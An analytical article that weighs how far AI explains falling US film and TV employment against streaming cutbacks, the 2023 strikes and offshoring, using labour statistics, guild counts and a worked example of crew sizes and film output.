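Few contract terms stop a studio from giving an effects artist's work to software, so effects jobs depend on how many films studios make and how many people each film needs. In the autumn of 2026, Affleck told Bloomberg that films using AI were being made with "the same number of people", and that "in fact, more people technically are being employed", Fore reported. He said he hadn't seen anyone use AI just to "smash costs".

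Affleck gave no numbers, but he could be right about the films he knows. A production that tries a new tool may well keep its usual crew and add a few specialists to run it. But his claim is about individual films, and larger crews don't help the workforce as a whole if studios make fewer films.

### When the jobs went

American film and video production had 234,000 jobs in February 2016 and 185,200 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). That is a loss of about 49,000 jobs, or 21 percent. The loss from the October 2022 peak of 289,100 is 36 percent. The industry gained 13,500 jobs in January 2026 and lost 15,000 in February. Because the monthly numbers vary this much, the table averages December, January and February of each winter.

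| Winter | Average jobs in production | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 281,600 | |
| 2022–23 | 246,000 | −13% |
| 2023–24 | 230,300 | −6% |
| 2024–25 | 198,200 | −14% |
| 2025–26 | 190,700 | −4% |

The job losses were heaviest before AI video was much use to a film crew, and they slowed in the last year. If AI were the main cause, they should have grown as the software improved and studios used more of it. The wider film and sound recording sector also shrank by about 4 percent in the year to March 2026, from 350,700 jobs to 337,400 (TheWrap, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March*, 2026), and lost another 3,600 in June (Manfredi, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*, 2026). Job totals alone can't rule out that AI is holding back a recovery that would otherwise have followed the strikes.

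Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reported that the US had lost 200,000 creative and media jobs since the release of ChatGPT. That starting point is misleading for film because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, a month after employment peaked, and production lost 52,600 jobs in the next two months. ChatGPT can't have replaced that many camera operators, carpenters and editors in two months. Some of the jobs came back, but in April 2023, just before the writers' strike, production was still 34,200 jobs below its November level, about a third of the whole fall to February 2026.

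### Other causes

Streaming companies ordered a huge number of series while they competed for subscribers, then cut back when investors wanted profits. Cable television was losing viewers at the same time. TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes* reports that the Writers Guild of America attributed its members' losses to both trends and to the studios' "prolonged unwillingness" to settle the 2023 strike. In a 2025 letter, *Employment Data Sheds a Light on Contraction's Impact*, WGA West's board told members that companies had "pulled back spending on content based on the demands of Wall Street". The letter doesn't mention AI, although the guild had been campaigning against its misuse for two years.

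The strikes stopped most scripted production for months. Production employment fell from 251,800 in April 2023 to 204,100 in October, then recovered to 232,800 by February 2024. The strikes therefore explain this drop better than they explain the second large drop, which came later in 2024, after they had ended.

Many productions also moved abroad. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (October 2026) summarises a report on this that several Hollywood unions commissioned. The share of major-studio films shot at least partly in the US fell from 66 to 54 percent, and those films' share of all major-studio cast and crew fell from 72 to 43 percent. The second share fell much further, so larger productions were probably the most likely to leave. The unions want the government to act, so they have a reason to stress foreign competition,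 but it would be odd for them to hide a threat from AI to do so.

Los Angeles has suffered most visibly. The Washington Times (2026) reported that television filming on location there fell from 18,560 days in 2021 to 6,582 in 2025, as productions went to Britain, Canada and Australia. The actor Noah Wyle told a congressional hearing that tax incentives elsewhere, the pandemic and the 2025 wildfires had all contributed. Hall (2026) cited a county analysis in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* showing that theatrical film production fell 52 percent between 2019 and 2025. AI could deepen the decline in location filming by reducing the days needed, as in Affleck's North Pole scene, but it can hardly have started it.

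The planned merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. is a danger to future jobs and can't explain the earlier losses.

### Fewer shows or fewer writers

Job losses among writers look much like those in the rest of the industry. The number of western guild members who reported earnings was 27 percent lower in 2025 than at its peak in 2022, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren't Spinning A Tale This Time*, a brief on a Deadline report. Average employment in film and video production fell by 31 percent over the same period. The two measures differ, since a writer who sold one script in a year counts as having earnings. But writers seem to have done slightly better than the rest of the industry, and they should have done clearly worse if chatbots had been replacing them in large numbers.

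The WGA's counts of series and writing jobs let readers separate two kinds of loss in television. The last column shows the number of writing jobs per series.

| Season | Series | Writing jobs | Jobs per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 345 | 3,011 | 8.7 |
| 2019–20 | 345 | 2,722 | 7.9 |
| 2022–23 | 362 | 3,138 | 8.7 |
| 2023–24 | 228 | 1,819 | 8.0 |

Writers lost 1,319 jobs between the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons. If each series had kept the same number of writers, the drop from 362 series to 228 would have eliminated about 1,160 jobs, or 88 percent of the loss. The other 12 percent came from smaller staffs. AI might account for some of that, but staffs were just as small in 2019–20, three years before ChatGPT. Junior writers' share of the jobs only fell from 26 percent to 25 percent, so the cuts didn't fall mainly on them. But staff writer is the lowest rank in these counts, which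 leave out the assistants and script readers whose tasks AI can do most easily.

The film figures are harder to interpret. Studios released 198 films under the guild's contract in 2022 and 197 in 2024, yet the number of screenwriters working in the first nine months of the year fell from 1,947 to 1,651, or 15 percent. Their combined earnings fell only 6 percent, from $356.9 million to $333.9 million, so average earnings per working screenwriter rose from about $183,000 to $202,000, before adjusting for inflation. This is consistent with studios giving more work to fewer people, as many writers fear.

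This is also what we would expect if studios had ordered fewer scripts. A script may take years to become a film, so ordering fewer scripts puts writers out of work long before it reduces the number of releases. The films released in 2024 came largely from scripts that studios had ordered before the strike.

There are a few reports of outright replacement. Erin Hill, who studies media at the University of California, San Diego, said that some showrunners have had "their staffs cut in favor of AI assistants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hollywood, Pro Sports Union Talks Primed to Rally Labor in 2026*. The article doesn't name the shows or give the number of writers. If this has happened on a handful of series, it would be serious for those writers but too small to see in the totals.

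### Where AI's effect is clearest

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of AI's share of the job losses in film and television. The most specific reports come from professionals quoted by People Matters, a human resources trade publication, who said AI was replacing whole layers of work in storyboarding, animation, post-production clean-up and character rigging (building the digital skeleton that lets an animator move a figure). Some creators reported savings of up to 90 percent on animation projects. These savings are best cases from people who chose to talk about them, and an independent animator's savings may not carry over to a studio feature.

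The evidence from visual effects covers hours of work rather than jobs, as with Netflix's tenfold speed-up on a shot in *The Eternaut*. If a sequence that used to take 1,000 hours now takes 100, the artists lose 900 hours of work when the production orders the same shots as before. They lose nothing if the production could never have afforded the sequence otherwise, which is how Netflix describes some of its uses of AI, and both situations can occur on the same film.

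Dubbing and script reading could plausibly lose jobs next, but there isn't much data on either. The new actors' contract requires consent before a producer dubs a performance with a digital replica, so producers must at least be interested in doing it. Chatbots can already summarise and assess a script, but studios don't publish how many readers they employ.

Official statistics are poorly suited to finding these effects. They put specialist post-production firms, including many effects houses, in a different category from production companies, and payroll counts leave out self-employed freelancers. An annual series in *Employment for Information*, a table in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, includes the self-employed, but it covers the whole film industry and doesn't break jobs down by occupation.

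### Twenty films with a hundred people each

Suppose an industry makes 20 films a year with a crew of 100 each, or 2,000 jobs in all. A new tool then cuts each crew to 80. To keep all 2,000 jobs, the industry has to make 25 films, or 25 percent more. The required increase grows quickly with the size of the cut. If crews shrink by half, output has to double. If they shrink by 70 percent, the saving projected in Affleck's patent application for extras and stand-ins, output has to more than triple.

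The savings would cover only part of the cost of the extra films. If each film costs $10 million, of which $4 million goes to a crew of 100, cutting 20 people saves $800,000 and lowers the cost to $9.2 million. If the studios put every dollar they save into more production, their old budget of $200 million pays for just under 22 films, which employ about 1,740 people. To keep all 2,000 people in work, the studios would have to make 25 films for $230 million, 15 percent more than they spent before, and they would have to spend even more if the tool's owner charges for it.

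Writing jobs, by contrast, would rise from 40 to about 43 if each film also hired two writers and the tool didn't change their work. A tool that only cuts production costs could therefore be good for screenwriters even while it reduces the number of crew jobs. This is one of the better reasons for a writer to hope that Affleck is right about how studios will use AI.

Investors will pay for more films only if they expect people to watch them. If each of the 20 films had a million viewers and the total audience stays the same, the 25 films will average 800,000 each. The cost per viewer rises from $10 to $11.50, even though each film costs less to make. A streaming service has a little more freedom because its subscribers pay by the month, but an extra film still has to attract new subscribers or keep existing ones. People already divide their limited free time among films, games, sport and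 social media.

Lower costs can also make new films worthwhile. A film that would earn $9.5 million loses money if it costs $10 million but makes a profit at $9.2 million. There may be many such films, perhaps for small audiences that studios now ignore. Affleck hoped for this in 2024 when he talked about the next *Good Will Hunting*. In the Chinese microdrama business, output rose enormously when costs collapsed. But AI generates nearly all of those serials, so each needs only a few people, and an industry with far more titles can still have fewer jobs.

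American studios have shown little sign of such a rise. They released 193 films under the writers' contract in 2019 and 197 in 2024. A 25 percent increase from the 2024 figure would be about 246. Sarandos has said Netflix will probably spend its savings on more programmes. The number of titles it releases over the next few years, and the size of their crews, will show whether it does.

### The 500 people in Singapore

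Affleck told Rogan that AI would take over rendering from "500 guys in Singapore" paid two dollars an hour. Audiences wouldn't notice if that cost were cut, and by his own figures it is small. Five hundred people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks would earn $2 million a year in total, or $4,000 each. He probably exaggerated how low the wage was, since Singapore is a rich country.

None of those jobs would show up in the American statistics. If a studio replaced the 500 with ten artists in California who operate an AI system, US film employment would rise by ten and worldwide film employment would fall by 490. Affleck's statement that films using AI employ more people could then be true of the crew he meets on set but not of the film's whole workforce. Some of the 500 might learn to run the new tools, or find better work in a country with plenty of other employers, but the 500 would still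 bear the burden of the change while the studio kept the savings.

A screenwriter in Los Angeles loses nothing directly when this happens. The example still weakens Affleck's reassurance, because he presents it as a harmless use of AI, and it isn't harmless to the people whose work is automated.

### How fast studios have adopted AI

Affleck also expected adoption to be slow and incremental, which would give people time to adjust. In post-production it has been fairly fast. In the spring of 2025, Netflix released *The Eternaut*, which it called its first series with finished generative AI footage. Little more than a year later, it had used generative AI on 300 titles. That count includes films with one repaired shot as well as films with many minutes of AI footage, so it is a better measure of how widely Netflix uses the software than of how much work the software does.

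AI took over Chinese microdramas in about a year, but the major studios have been slower to use it for scripts and performers. Companies seem to adopt AI quickly where a bad result costs little, as in a microdrama, or where an artist can check the work shot by shot. They have more to lose by filming a bad script.

Affleck's description therefore fits screenwriting, at least for now, better than it fits editing or video made for phones. Even gradual change can remove a lot of jobs. If crews shrank by 4 percent a year, few people on a set would notice from one film to the next, but a crew of 100 would have about 82 people after five years.

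### Data that would settle the question for writers

A general decline and replacement by AI both leave fewer writers in work, but they should leave different traces in the guild's records.

| Measure | If studios make less | If AI replaces writers |
|---|---|---|
| Films and series made | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Writers per series | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Paid weeks per writer | Stays about the same | Falls |
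| First drafts compared with rewrites | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Scripts that studios develop per film released | May fall for a while | Stays the same or rises, with fewer paid writers on each |

In television, weeks of work matter because a studio bound by the minimum staffing rule may hire writers for less time, and a count of jobs would not show this. For films, the most useful measure is the ratio of first drafts to rewrites. The new fee for page-one rewrites should make the heaviest rewrites easier to count.

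A fall in the number of writers per series could still come from ordinary budget cuts. The best way to check would be to compare series that use AI in development with similar series from the same studio that don't, before and after the studio adopted it. The guild knows whom its members work for and what they earn, but only the studios know where they have used AI, and their talks with the guild about it can be confidential.
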